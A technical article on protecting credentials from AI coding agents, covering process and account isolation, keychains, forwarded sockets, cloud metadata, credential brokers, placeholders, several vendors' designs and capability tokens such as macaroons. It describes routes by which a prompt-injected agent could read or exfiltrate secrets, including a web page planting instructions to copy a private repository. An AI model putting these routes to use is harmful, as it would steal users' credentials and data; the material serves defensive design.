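Several of these routes are open only because the agent shares an account with the program that holds the secret. If the agent has its own unprivileged account, the kernel denies it access to the other program's memory, environment and private files. The drawbacks are mostly inconveniences. Tools in the developer's home folder may be unavailable to the agent, and files it creates belong to a different user.

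Even with separate accounts, any user can by default see the command line that started each process, including any password in it. The `hidepid` option, described in Linux man-pages' *proc(5)*, hides these details from other users. It doesn't hide a user's processes from that user's other programs, so it doesn't help while the agent and developer share an account. It can also break monitoring software that has to see every process. Linux Audit's *Linux system hardening* suggests exempting a group for such software, in which case the agent's account has to stay out of that group.

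A process namespace gives a group of programs its own list of running processes. Programs inside can't address a process outside the namespace, so they can't inspect its memory, even if both run under the same account. Containers normally use one. The separation fails if someone shares the host's process list with the container for debugging, and it doesn't protect a secret in the same container as the agent.

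A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent its own kernel, so that taking over this kernel exposes only what is inside the machine. gVisor is an intermediate option that handles a container's requests to the operating system in a separate program instead of passing them straight to the host's kernel. In Maiti's deployment, it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. The delay hardly mattered there because the agents spent most of their time waiting for a model, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond each time. A coding agent compiling a large project would probably notice the slower reads.

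A virtual machine keeps software inside it from reading the host's memory, but whoever controls the host can ordinarily read the virtual machine's memory unless the hardware encrypts it. The agent therefore belongs inside the virtual machine and the secret outside it.

### Files and keychains

Programs save credentials in files so that users don't have to log in every time. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that a tool run by an agent inherits the agent's access to the file system, including stored credentials, even when the tool can't see the conversation.

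A separate account protects these files only if their permissions are set correctly. In Maiti's audit, every account on the machine could read one agent's settings file, which held all of that agent's stored credentials.

Hiding files from a coding agent is hard because the agent needs so many of them to work. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on GitHub Actions. GitHub wanted these agents to have no access to secrets, but they needed the compilers and scripts already installed on the machine. It therefore gives the agent's container read-only access to the machine's whole file system, then covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent could still read a secret in any folder that GitHub forgot to cover. If GitHub shared only the project folder instead, forgetting to share a needed file would break the build but wouldn't expose a secret.

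Keychains improve on plain files by attaching a list of permitted programs to each secret. On macOS, any other program needs the user's approval, usually given with a password. *Skipping the lock*, published in 2026 by the security company Silverfort, reports that this protection didn't work for Claude Code's own login. Claude Code had created its keychain entry through a general-purpose Apple utility, and macOS by default lets the program that creates an entry read it without warning. Any process under the user's account can run that utility, so any of them could use it to read the login without the user's approval.

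Any such process could read the entry without a prompt. The entry held an access token, a long-lived refresh token and the tokens for any MCP servers the user had connected. Silverfort confirmed this on version 2.1.185. Anthropic's desktop app doesn't have the problem, because it encrypts its tokens in a file and ties the keychain entry for the encryption key to the app's own signature. When Silverfort tried to read that entry, macOS asked for the password.

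Anthropic closed the report as out of scope, arguing that processes run by the same user are fully trusted and that per-program access lists add no meaningful boundary between them. It later said it was tracking a tighter access list as a hardening improvement. Its first argument has some merit because malware running as the user can do plenty of damage without this entry. The argument is less convincing for an unsandboxed agent, which may be following a stranger's instructions.

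Tying the entry to Claude Code's signature would close the route Silverfort found, but an automated job that reads the entry through another program would then stop at a prompt with no one there to answer it. Silverfort, which sells identity-security products, says defenders can at least watch for unexpected readers on Linux and Windows, where the login is in an ordinary file. Such an alert comes only after the token has been read, though it may still limit what a thief does with it.

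### Forwarded sockets

Some programs offer services through a socket, an endpoint that other programs can connect to. An agent that can connect to the socket can use the service and, through it, any authority the service has.

The program ssh-agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, keeps private SSH keys in memory and signs login challenges on request. An environment variable gives child programs the path to its socket. Agent forwarding lets users logged in to a remote machine keep using the keys on their laptops, for example to download a private repository. Anyone who can open the forwarded socket, including an AI agent running under the user's remote account, can request signatures for as long as the connection lasts. They cannot read the key, but they can use the signatures to log in to any server that accepts it.

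Turning off forwarding closes this route on the remote machine, but it also breaks the downloads that depended on it. OpenSSH can also ask the user to confirm each signature or limit a key to certain destinations. Confirmation doesn't suit an agent that works overnight, and a destination limit still lets the agent log in to the permitted servers.

Access to the socket of Docker, a program for running containers, is usually more dangerous. Docker's background service normally runs as root and can start a container with any of the host's folders attached. An agent that can send commands through the socket can therefore reach nearly every file on the host, even if its own container is well isolated. Developers share the socket because agents need to build container images or start test databases.

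GitHub's design connects the host's Docker socket to the trusted gateway that launches MCP servers, not to the agent's container. An agent that needs Docker can have a separate copy of the service inside a virtual machine, where it can attach only the virtual machine's folders. Running the Docker service without root is easier, but the agent can still reach the files of whichever account runs the service.

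### Cloud metadata endpoints

Cloud providers give each virtual server an internal address where its programs can look up information about the server. If the owner has assigned the server a role, meaning an identity with permissions, programs can also get temporary credentials for that role from the same address. Developers therefore don't have to store a permanent key on the server.

The endpoint generally identifies the server, not the program or account making the request, so any program that can reach the address can request the credentials, even from a clean environment or a separate user account. Amazon's newer version requires the caller to obtain a session token first. This stops attackers who can only trick a web application into fetching an address, but code running on the server can still obtain the token.

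Blocking the metadata endpoint for the agent's processes works better, as does giving the server no role or one with very few permissions. However, the block breaks cloud tools that get their credentials from the endpoint. In Maiti's deployment, the network rules let the security-audit agents reach the endpoint but didn't list it for the research or operations agents. An audit agent with this access needs at least as much protection as the agents it checks.

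### Logs, error messages and the model's context

Any secret in a command's output also reaches the model's context and the session record. A test framework may print its environment when a test fails, and a network library in debug mode may print the headers of each request, including the token.

An agent can find a secret in old logs. GitHub lists workflow logs among the places where a prompt-injected agent with shell access could find credentials, along with configuration files, SSH keys and `/proc`. An agent that reads a log to diagnose a failure may see a key that an earlier job printed. The agent could then publish the key in an issue or a pull request, so GitHub's system holds back the agent's proposed changes until a filter has removed any secrets.

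Filters work best on values that were supplied to them in advance or that have a recognizable format. They can miss a key that a program has encoded or split across lines, and a strict filter may delete harmless strings that a developer needs to understand an error. Turning off debug output prevents some leaks but also removes useful detail. GitHub's proxy logs authenticated requests so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did, but a security log like this is safe to keep only if it leaves out the token.

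### A build tool and a cloud key

Suppose a developer's shell start-up file sets a cloud key as an environment variable on a Linux laptop. The developer opens a terminal, starts a coding agent without a sandbox and asks it to fix a failing build. The key isn't in the prompt, the project or the tool descriptions. The model asks for the build tool, and the harness runs it. Copies of the key may then exist in all these places:

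1. *The start-up file*, which holds the original.
2. *The shell's memory.* The shell set the variable after it started, so its own environment file in `/proc` doesn't show the key.
3. *The harness*, which inherited the variable when it started. Its environment file does show the key.
4. *The build tool*, which inherited the variable from the harness.
5. *The build tool's children*, such as the compiler, the test runner and any install script in a downloaded package.
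6. *A background helper*, if the build tool leaves one running to speed up the next build. It may still have the key after the agent exits.
7. *The disk*, if one of these programs crashes and leaves a core dump, or if the system moves its memory to swap.
8. *The build log*, if a failing test prints its environment. The harness then sends the key to the model provider as part of the context and saves it in the session record.

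The model hasn't looked for anything, and an ordinary build that runs without errors can produce all but the last two kinds of copy. If the developer deletes the variable from the start-up file and the shell, the other copies remain.

**With a clean environment**, the harness starts the build tool with only a few harmless variables. The build tool, its children and its helper no longer receive the key, which prevents many accidental leaks, such as a failing test printing the key from its environment. But the build tool still runs as the developer, so a clean environment does little against code that searches for keys. Such code can open the start-up file, and it can read the harness's environment file whatever the Yama setting. The key may also return by accident if the harness runs commands through a shell that reads the start-up file again.

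**With a separate user**, the harness also runs the build tool under another account. The kernel then stops the build tool from reading the harness's memory and environment. It also blocks access to the start-up file if the file's permissions are strict, but they often aren't, because such files normally contain nothing secret. The clean environment is still necessary because changing accounts doesn't by itself remove variables. An inherited descriptor would also still work. The harness still runs as the developer, so the model can use the built-in file tool to read the start-up file. Closing that path requires moving the whole agent to the other account.

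The developer runs the whole agent inside a **virtual machine**, shares only the project folder and passes in no cloud credentials. The start-up file and the original shell, which both hold the key, stay outside. A program in the virtual machine can therefore crash, print its environment or read every file there without exposing the key. It could still find a key in the project's own `.env` file, or in a home folder that the developer shared for convenience. The harness also needs its own key for the model provider, and that key is now inside the virtual machine too.

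If the build needs the cloud key, for instance to download a private package, it now fails. Passing the variable into the virtual machine would fix this, but it would also recreate most of the copies of the key inside the machine.

### Routes and defenses compared

| Route | Opening condition | Defense | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited environment | The parent passes on its variables, as it does by default | Start each child with a short list of variables | The parent keeps its copy, and a new shell may reload the key |
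| Another process's environment | Same account and a dumpable target | Separate account, process namespace or non-dumpable target | Yama doesn't cover it, and root can still read it |
| Inherited open files | No close-on-exec flag | Set the flag when opening the file, or close unneeded files before starting the program | One forgotten flag is enough |
| Live memory | Same account, a dumpable target and permission to attach | Separate account, Yama, non-dumpable target or virtual machine | Root can get past most of these settings, and user namespaces weaken Yama |
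| Crash dumps | A crash while dumps are on | Zero size limit or non-dumpable program | Some dump handlers may ignore the limit |
| Swap | Memory shortage or suspension to disk | Locked memory and disk encryption | Suspend mode can save locked memory, and root can read the disk while the system runs |
| Credential files | Same account or loose permissions | Separate account, or share only the project folder | Keys inside the project |
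| Keychain entries | The list of permitted programs includes one that anyone can run | Tie the entry to the application's signature | The permitted application can still leak the secret |
| ssh-agent socket | The agent can open the socket | No forwarding, confirmation of each use or destination limits | Misuse of the logins that remain |
| Docker socket | The agent can send commands to Docker's service | Withhold the socket, or run a separate service in a virtual machine | Secrets inside that virtual machine |
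| Metadata endpoint | The server has a role and the agent can reach the address | Block the address, or assign no role | A trusted program on the server may pass on its credentials |
| Logs and context | A program prints the secret | Keep the secret out of the program, and filter its output | Filters miss encoded or split values |

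## Can a broker add the credential after the request leaves the agent?

A broker is a trusted process outside the sandbox that holds credentials and makes or completes authenticated requests for the agent. It can add a registry's key to an outgoing request, for example, so that a build can fetch a private package without holding the key. This method works well with services that accept a fixed key in a request header, as most web services do. GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Docker all offer some version of it. It works less well when a service expects a signature instead of the key, or repeats the key in its reply. A broker that holds many keys is also a valuable target for attackers.

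### One request, step by step

In ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial from a company that makes tools for machine-learning workflows, an agent has to look up a fact in a private wiki that answers only requests with a valid token. Three containers run on a laptop: a mock wiki, a proxy that holds the token, and the sandbox where the agent's commands run.

1. Before the agent starts, software on the host fetches the wiki token from a secret store and gives the proxy a map of which header belongs to which host. The sandbox receives neither the map nor the name of the secret.
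2. The agent runs a command that asks the wiki for a page, with no token attached.
3. A setting in the sandbox's environment sends the request to the proxy instead of straight to the wiki.
4. The proxy finds the wiki in its map, adds an authorization header with the real token, and forwards the request.
5. The wiki checks the token and replies, and the proxy passes the page back to the sandbox.

The tutorial's wiki uses unencrypted HTTP, which makes step 4 easy. Real services use HTTPS, which encrypts each request so that nobody between the sandbox and the service can read or change it. The broker therefore has to be the endpoint of the sandbox's encrypted connection. It presents a stand-in certificate for the destination, signed by a certificate authority that the operator has configured the sandbox to trust. It then decrypts the request, adds the credential and sends the request to the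 real service over a second encrypted connection.

Pluto Security saw this arrangement when it examined Anthropic's hosted agents from inside a sandbox in April 2026. Anthropic's proxy decrypted all the encrypted traffic and re-signed it under a certificate authority labeled "TLS Inspection CA". A broker like this can read whatever the agent sends through it, so its operator has to be trustworthy with the data as well as the keys.

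When a program lets its user set the service's address, the broker doesn't have to impersonate another site. GitHub and NVIDIA handle language model traffic this way, pointing the agent's software at a proxy that holds the model key.

Checking the destination keeps the key from going to the wrong server. OpenAI uses two lists for its hosted sandboxes, one of hosts the sandbox may contact and one of hosts for which the proxy may supply a given secret. The second list takes exact host names, without wildcards, and the proxy supplies secrets only over HTTPS.

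Anthropic also lets developers omit the list of hosts that can receive a secret. It warns that the sandbox's network policy is then the only limit on where the secret can go. Pluto Security found that the default network policy allowed access to the whole internet. With that policy and no host list, the proxy would attach the secret to a request for any server the agent named, including an attacker's. Anthropic strongly recommends listing the hosts, which prevents this.

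### Placeholders

Many command-line programs won't start unless they find a key in an environment variable. Brokers get around this with a meaningless placeholder string in place of the key. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes this method for Google's Gemini agents. The agent sets up GitHub's command-line tool with the token "dummy", which passes the tool's check, and a proxy substitutes the real token when a request leaves for GitHub.

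Anthropic added placeholders to Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers, during the 2026 beta. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists the Notion and Sentry command-line tools among those that work with placeholders. The customer registers a key in a vault (a credential store), along with a variable name and a list of hosts.

The risk of exposing the key depends on which part of the request the broker searches for the placeholder. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the proxy can replace the placeholder in the headers, the body or both, and it does both by default. Replacing it in the body is riskier because agents often assemble the body from material they are working with. If the placeholder ended up in the text of a page that the agent saved to an approved service, the service would store the real key in that page, and the agent could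 read it back. Restricting replacement to headers prevents this, and few services need the key anywhere else.

The broker sends a placeholder unchanged if it is in the wrong place or bound for an unlisted host. The service then rejects the placeholder, which is useless to anyone who sees it, and the rejection gives the developer a clue to what went wrong.

Placeholders also make it easier to replace a key, because nothing in the sandbox has to change. Anthropic's proxy picks up a new key during a running session, while OpenAI's sandboxes keep using the old one until the developer starts a new session. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it with the service that issued it, so after a suspected leak the owner still has to revoke it there.

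### Session tokens

A broker that serves many sandboxes has to identify which one is calling. It can require a session token, a credential that works only with the broker. When Claude calls an MCP tool in Managed Agents, the call goes to a proxy along with a token tied to the session. The proxy uses that token to find the right credential in the vault and calls the outside service. Anthropic reports that the harness never receives the credential either, so the credential can't leak from the harness into the model's context.

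The sandbox can usually read tokens of this kind. Pluto Security found one for Anthropic's outbound proxy in ten environment variables. The agent could read the token, which lasted four hours, but could not alter it because it was digitally signed. When the testers presented it from a different container, the proxy refused the request. A thief who copied it to another machine would therefore have gained little, unlike a thief with an ordinary bearer token.

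The token did reveal, among other things, the customer's organization number and the full list of hosts that the sandbox could contact, including six Anthropic addresses that the customer had not configured. That list would help an attacker who planned to send data out. Pluto Security suggests replacing the token with a random string that has no readable contents.

### Where the broker has to run

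A broker running under the agent's own account would protect very little, because the agent could read the broker's environment or memory through the access that programs run by the same user have to each other. ZenML's proxy keeps its map of real tokens in an environment variable, so only the separation between the proxy's container and the agent's sandbox keeps the agent from reading them there. Listing the environment variables in both containers, as the tutorial suggests, reveals the full wiki token in the proxy but not in the sandbox.

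GitHub Actions jobs have no such isolation by default. GitHub notes that all parts of a job share one virtual machine and one zone of trust, with keys in variables and settings files that every process can see. Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, tells customers that when the broker and agent share a machine, the safety of brokering depends on the agent's sandbox.

The broker therefore has to run under its own account and outside the agent's process table. The agent must be able to reach the broker's proxy port, but not its administration interface, its secret store or a cloud metadata address that would hand out credentials for the broker's own role. The broker should also be the agent's only route to outside networks. In Pluto Security's test, removing the proxy settings left the sandbox unable to look up host names or connect to outside addresses, and the metadata addresses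 didn't respond.

Being able to bypass the broker doesn't by itself give an agent access to a key. ZenML's laptop demo allows a bypass, but an agent that contacts the wiki directly gets a 401 error because it has no token. However, an agent that can bypass the broker can send out data that the broker would have blocked.

The broker's inputs need the same protection. Docker's sandboxes can obtain a secret by running a command on the host, such as one that prints the user's GitHub token. If that command used a script in a folder shared with the sandbox, the agent could rewrite the script and the host would run it with the user's full access. Docker's *Manage credentials* therefore tells users to keep such scripts, and everything they load, outside any folder the sandbox can write to.

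### Five systems

GitHub's Agentic Workflows divides secrets among several containers. One container runs a proxy that holds the language model key and forwards the agent's model traffic. Another holds the GitHub access token and runs the GitHub MCP server, and a gateway controls access to that server. The agent runs separately, on a private network that connects to the outside through a firewall. Someone who broke into the model proxy would get the model key but not the GitHub token. GitHub also checks what the agent tries to write, because an agent without secrets can still do damage.

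Anthropic's Managed Agents run the harness, the program that calls Claude, outside the sandbox container where Claude's code runs. A vault holds customers' credentials for outside services. Opening a pull request requires two of these credentials: a repository token to push the branch and a separate login for GitHub's MCP server to create the pull request.

Claude Cowork runs on the user's computer, where there is no remote vault. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a token that lasts one session and has fewer permissions than the user. Anthropic can revoke this token without logging the user out. A proxy inside the virtual machine passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token. Anthropic added this rule after an attacker used their own key to get files out through the approved address.

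That proxy runs inside the sandbox, which breaks the rule about placing a broker outside it. Anthropic put it there because its servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's request. This placement is weaker because code that took control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy. That code would gain a session token with limited permissions, but not the keychain.

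Docker's sandboxes also run locally, with a proxy on the host that takes keys from the operating system's keychain. The sandbox usually contains only the words "proxy-managed" in place of the key. On a Linux server without a keychain, Docker falls back to a file that any program running under the user's account can read, though a properly isolated agent cannot. An add-on can also turn off masking for OAuth logins, which puts the real token in the sandbox.

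OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, protects the model key more clearly than it protects other credentials. Its router removes any credential that the sandbox attaches to a model request and adds the real one. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* says that agents never see real API keys. But it also describes a gateway that puts credentials into the sandbox at start-up, as environment variables for services such as GitHub and GitLab. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether those variables hold real keys or placeholders. If they hold real keys, the claim is true only of the model key.

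In an NVIDIA tutorial, the user pastes a GitHub access token into the conversation with Claude, which puts the token in the model's context and the session record. Claude's first push then fails, but only because NVIDIA's default policy blocks writes to GitHub. That policy limits what Claude can do with the token but doesn't keep it out of the context or the record.

| System | Model key | Other credentials | In the sandbox |
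|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Separate proxy container | Containers for MCP servers | No secrets by design |
| Managed Agents | With the harness, outside the sandbox | Vault | Placeholders and a proxy token |
| Cowork | Host keychain | Host keychain | Revocable session token |
| Docker sandboxes | Host keychain | Host keychain | Placeholders, and real tokens if an add-on opts out |
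| OpenShell | Router outside the sandbox | Gateway, which passes variables to the sandbox | Possibly real keys |

### The Git token in Managed Agents

Anthropic's descriptions of Managed Agents don't make clear whether the agent can read the repository token. The company's engineers write that they use the token to clone the repository and then "wire it into the local git remote". That would ordinarily mean saving the token in plain text in the repository's settings file, where any program in the sandbox could read it. They add that the agent pushes and pulls without handling the token, but this would be true even if the token were in that file, because Git would read it for the agent.

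The official instructions don't answer this question. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* states that the API never returns the token to the developer who supplied it, but that doesn't show whether the token is in the sandbox.

The clearest statement is in *Managed Agents*, a developer reference that appears to be Anthropic's own and circulates in a third party's software package. It says the token is "never placed inside the container". A Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds the token after the request leaves the container, and code in the container can't read it. Anthropic does the same in the web version of Claude Code.

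So the agent very probably can't read the token, and the engineers' phrase may just mean they point Git at the proxy. But the only evidence is a copied document and an analogy with a sister product. A customer who needs certainty can start a session with a disposable token and search the sandbox for it.

### Corvic's test

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, from inside the sandbox, which few other published studies have done. The agent's code receives only the name of a connector, a record that ties a credential to one web address. The broker adds the credential to requests for that address. They ran 16 probes in seven areas, and every result matched what they had specified in advance.

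Five probes checked that the broker attached credentials only for the configured host. There were two probes each for environment variables, files, leaks to other sites, cloud metadata addresses, and whether the calling program could see the credential. The last probe checked that an authorized call worked.

The test needed a successful GitHub call because a sandbox with no network connection would also leak nothing. The code then called three public services that return the headers they receive, and none showed a credential. With the GitHub connector attached, a call to OpenAI failed for lack of a login, which is correct because the GitHub token should not have gone there. Requests to the metadata addresses of Google's and Amazon's clouds timed out after six seconds.

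Kenney and colleagues report one failed connector separately from the 16 security results. It was for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Someone had configured the vault to send the key in an authorization header, but FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address, so it returned a missing-key error. No secret leaked. Still, a developer whose connector fails like this may be tempted to paste the key into the sandbox to get it working, so a broker needs a test call for each service as well as secure storage.

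Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats with and without the vault. Each score is the threat's likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to another site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
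| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores are judgments by people rating their own employer's product, not probabilities, but their ordering is believable. A vault doesn't narrow a token's permissions, so the score for excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15. Prompt injection drops further, to 12, because an attacker can no longer take the key but can still steer the agent. The drop from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets looks too large, because a vault gives users a better place for a key but can't stop them from pasting one into a chat. Kenney and colleagues list detecting pasted keys as a separate measure.

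The probes also mostly tested normal conditions. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, an approved service that turns hostile, or an approved name that starts pointing to another machine. The services that repeat headers were all unapproved, so the broker never attached a credential for them to repeat.

### Services that send the secret back

An approved service can return the credential it received, for instance in an error message that quotes the request's headers. The credential then enters the sandbox in an ordinary reply, and the harness puts it in the model's context.

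Docker's proxy searches replies for any custom secret it has just inserted, meaning one that the user has tied to particular hosts and headers. It masks the original value and three common encodings of it. Masking can make a reply unreadable to the program that asked for it. If the proxy can't check a reply properly, as with a partial download, it returns an error instead. Docker warns that the filter can miss a secret that a service has split across fields, and that it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous two-way traffic.

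A filter can recognize only the secrets it has been given. Some services take a long-lived secret and return a new, temporary token that the broker has no record of. Anthropic's proxy replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so the new token arrives in the sandbox in full. Anthropic advises making the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the resulting token in the vault. This works, but someone then has to renew the token when it expires. For MCP logins that use OAuth, Anthropic's vault renews the token automatically.

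Approving fewer hosts reduces the number of services that could echo a secret back to the agent, but it doesn't help when a service the agent needs does this. A rule that allows only certain paths can keep the agent away from a known diagnostic page.

### Redirects

A web service can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the client to try another address. If the program in the sandbox follows the redirect, the broker receives a new request and checks its address as usual. An unapproved host gets a placeholder or nothing. But a broker that follows redirects itself could forward the header it has just added, sending the credential to an unapproved host. The broker can avoid this by returning each redirect to the client and checking every request separately.

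This problem is harder for a broker to avoid with container registries, which store packaged software. A registry may tell the client to log in at a different address, so the server controls where the password goes. Docker's proxy accepts login addresses on the registry's own host and a few known pairings of registry and login address. For anything else, the user has to approve the exact host and path in advance, and the proxy will refuse an address with even an extra slash at the end. This will be inconvenient for people who run private registries, but a looser match would let a compromised registry redirect the password to an address that the user hadn't approved.

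### Signed requests and pinned certificates

In some systems, the client never sends the secret. Amazon's cloud has the client use its secret key to compute a signature over the contents of each request, and Amazon's servers verify the signature. If a program computes the signature from a placeholder, the signature is invalid, and the broker can't fix it by replacing the placeholder with the real key. Replacement also doesn't help when a program checks the format of its key before it starts, although a placeholder in the right format may pass the check.

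Signing has to happen where the real key is. OpenAI tells developers to keep the key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the signed operation. A broker could also compute the signature, but it would need code for each signing scheme. For Git over SSH, Docker forwards the user's ssh-agent, which signs on the host.

Certificate pinning causes a different failure. Some programs accept only a particular certificate for their service, to guard against interception. A broker intercepts the connection and presents its own certificate, so the program rejects that certificate and stops. If the program has a setting for the service's address or for trusted certificates, the operator can use it to admit the broker. Otherwise, the broker could let the encrypted connection through untouched, but then it couldn't add the key and the agent would need a real one, so a tool outside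 the sandbox is again the better choice.

### The broker as a target

Collecting credentials in one place gives attackers a single target. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed unauthorized access to the secrets of Spaces, its service for hosting applications, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. Although the disclosure doesn't show that the intruders took or used every secret, as Kenney and colleagues point out, users had to act as though they might have.

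Scattering keys across projects is hardly safer than keeping them in a vault. The security company GitGuardian counted almost 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2024, though Kenney and colleagues treat that figure with some caution because it depends on GitGuardian's own detectors. A vault at least has an owner who can monitor it and replace every credential in it after a break-in.

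A broker is also powerful new software, often written in-house. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools in its products have been dependable, and that its own custom proxy was the part that failed in Cowork. Before launching code execution in claude.ai, its chat product, the company had focused its review on the newer components it had built around those tools.

Someone can misuse a credential stored in a vault without being able to read it. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the blogger hi120ki describes a flaw in how Managed Agents shared vaults in April 2026. Any workspace member with access to the workspace's API key could start a session with any vault in that workspace. Suppose Alice and Bob each store a login for Notion, a note-taking service. Bob could attach Alice's vault to his session, and his agent could then read and edit her notes with her permissions, even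 though he had never seen her token. Anthropic's console warned users about this when they saved a credential. hi120ki proposes limiting the console to administrators and giving everyone else an interface that stores only their own logins and always attaches their own vault.

Operators can also limit what an intruder gains by breaking in. GitHub's separate containers do this by dividing the keys. Docker's broker can store a reference to a secret in 1Password or Amazon's secrets manager instead of the secret, and fetch the value when a request needs it. By default it keeps most fetched values for 55 minutes, but a user can have it fetch them every time. An intruder who controls the running broker can still make it fetch those values, so each token's permissions and lifetime matter as much as they would without a broker.

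## What changes if the agent receives capabilities instead of credentials?

A broker keeps the key away from the agent but usually applies it to any request the broker's rules allow. If the key is a GitHub token for forty repositories, the agent may be able to use all forty, even when the task concerns one. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants stated rights to it. An agent with a capability for one repository has no authority over the other thirty-nine, even if an attacker persuades it to try to access them.

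Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea of capabilities to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. The usual argument for them comes from an incident about a decade later, in which a company lost a billing file.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler from a system directory called SYSX and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a SYSX file on which language features people used. To let it write this file, the staff gave the compiler a license to write to any file in SYSX, its home directory.

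The billing records were also in the SYSX directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write its debugging output there. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the records. In the version in UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, updating the billing file is part of the compiler's job. In Hardy's original, the compiler had no reason to use that file, and its permission covered the file only because it was stored in SYSX.

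The identity check worked as designed, because the request came from the compiler and the compiler had permission. Checking the user's identity instead would have saved the billing file, but it would have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics when ordinary users ran it. A separate list of permitted programs for each file wouldn't solve the problem either. The compiler would have to be on the statistics file's list, so a user could destroy that file the same way.

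Hardy also considers having the compiler check file names. It can't refuse every name in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse every name in SYSX either, because some users may have legitimate access to files there. Refusing only the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of two authorities to use, its own or the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two.

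With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a reference to an output file that the user can write to. The compiler holds a separate reference to the statistics file and uses each for its own purpose. A user who can't write to the billing file has no reference to pass on, even if they know the file's name. Unix file descriptors work roughly like this. When a user redirects a program's output to a file, the shell opens the file with the user's permissions and the program writes to the descriptor it receives.

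### The same attack through a web page

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in the repository `website`, and the agent looks up an error message online. An attacker has added a line to one of the pages the agent finds, telling it to copy the settings from the repository `payroll` into its pull request.

| At Tymshare | With the agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The user who supplies a file name | The author of the web page |
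| The billing file's name | The name `payroll` in the page's text |
| The license for all of SYSX | A token for all the developer's repositories |
| The statistics file, the reason for the license | `website`, the reason for the token |
| The operating system checks the compiler's license | GitHub checks the token |

If the agent follows the instruction, GitHub receives a valid token that covers `payroll` and returns the files. A broker that approves requests by host would still add the token. If the agent has only a capability for `website`, the attempt fails because the page can name `payroll` but can't grant access to it.

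The compiler's programmers knew which part of their code handled the user's file, so they could have made that part use the user's reference. A language model, by contrast, reads the task and the web page as one text and then chooses which of its capabilities to use. If the task requires reading `payroll` and writing to a public repository, the agent has both capabilities, and text on the page may lead it to copy data from `payroll` to the repository. The protection therefore depends on giving the agent different capabilities for each task.

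*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls every agent that acts for a chain of delegators a potential confused deputy, and would limit it to the permissions that everyone in the chain has. This stops a sub-agent from gaining authority through delegation, but the web page's author is not in the chain, so the rule doesn't separate the page author's wishes from the developer's.

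### References that can't leave the machine

On a single machine, the operating system or the programming language can protect a capability. A file descriptor is a small number, such as 5, and the kernel keeps the real reference in a table for that process, so an agent could post the number publicly without giving anyone access to the file.

*L3M* (2026) uses the programming language Lean to apply this idea to an agent's tools. Each capability is a value that only one module of the program can construct, and the capability for files includes the folders where the agent may write. The model sees only the tools that its capabilities cover. *Agent libOS* (2026) also checks each operation against the calling process's capabilities, its budget and any limit on the task.

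An outside service such as GitHub can't look up a reference in a laptop's kernel, so a capability for that service has to travel as data, and cryptography has to prevent forgery. That data can be copied, so the problem of who should hold it returns.

### How a macaroon narrows a token

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that its holder can weaken without contacting the service that issued it. The holder does this by adding caveats, which are conditions that a request has to meet. Deriving a weaker permission from a stronger one is called attenuation.

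The construction uses HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the value for a new message, and the value doesn't reveal the key. The service keeps a root key K and gives each macaroon an identifier, id. The first signature is

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

and each new caveat produces the next signature, with the old one as the key:

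sᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sᵢ, caveat)

The macaroon consists of the identifier, the list of caveats and the latest signature only. Suppose a code-hosting service issued its tokens this way. At 14:00, a developer's harness wants to give an agent ten minutes of read access to one repository:

| Caveat added | New signature | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) | Everything the developer can do |
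| `repository = acme/website` | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat) | Any action in that repository |
| `operation = read` | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat) | Reading that repository |
| `time < 14:10` | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, caveat) | Reading it until 14:10 |

The agent receives the identifier, the three caveats and s₃. When the agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₃, and then checks that the request meets every caveat.

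To remove the time limit, the agent would have to present s₂. It has only s₃, and computing s₂ from s₃ would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output. Changing the repository's name would require s₀, which the agent can't recover either. The agent can add a limit, such as restricting access to one folder, because that needs only s₃ as the key. Adding `time < 20:00` would not extend its access, because the earlier time limit still applies.

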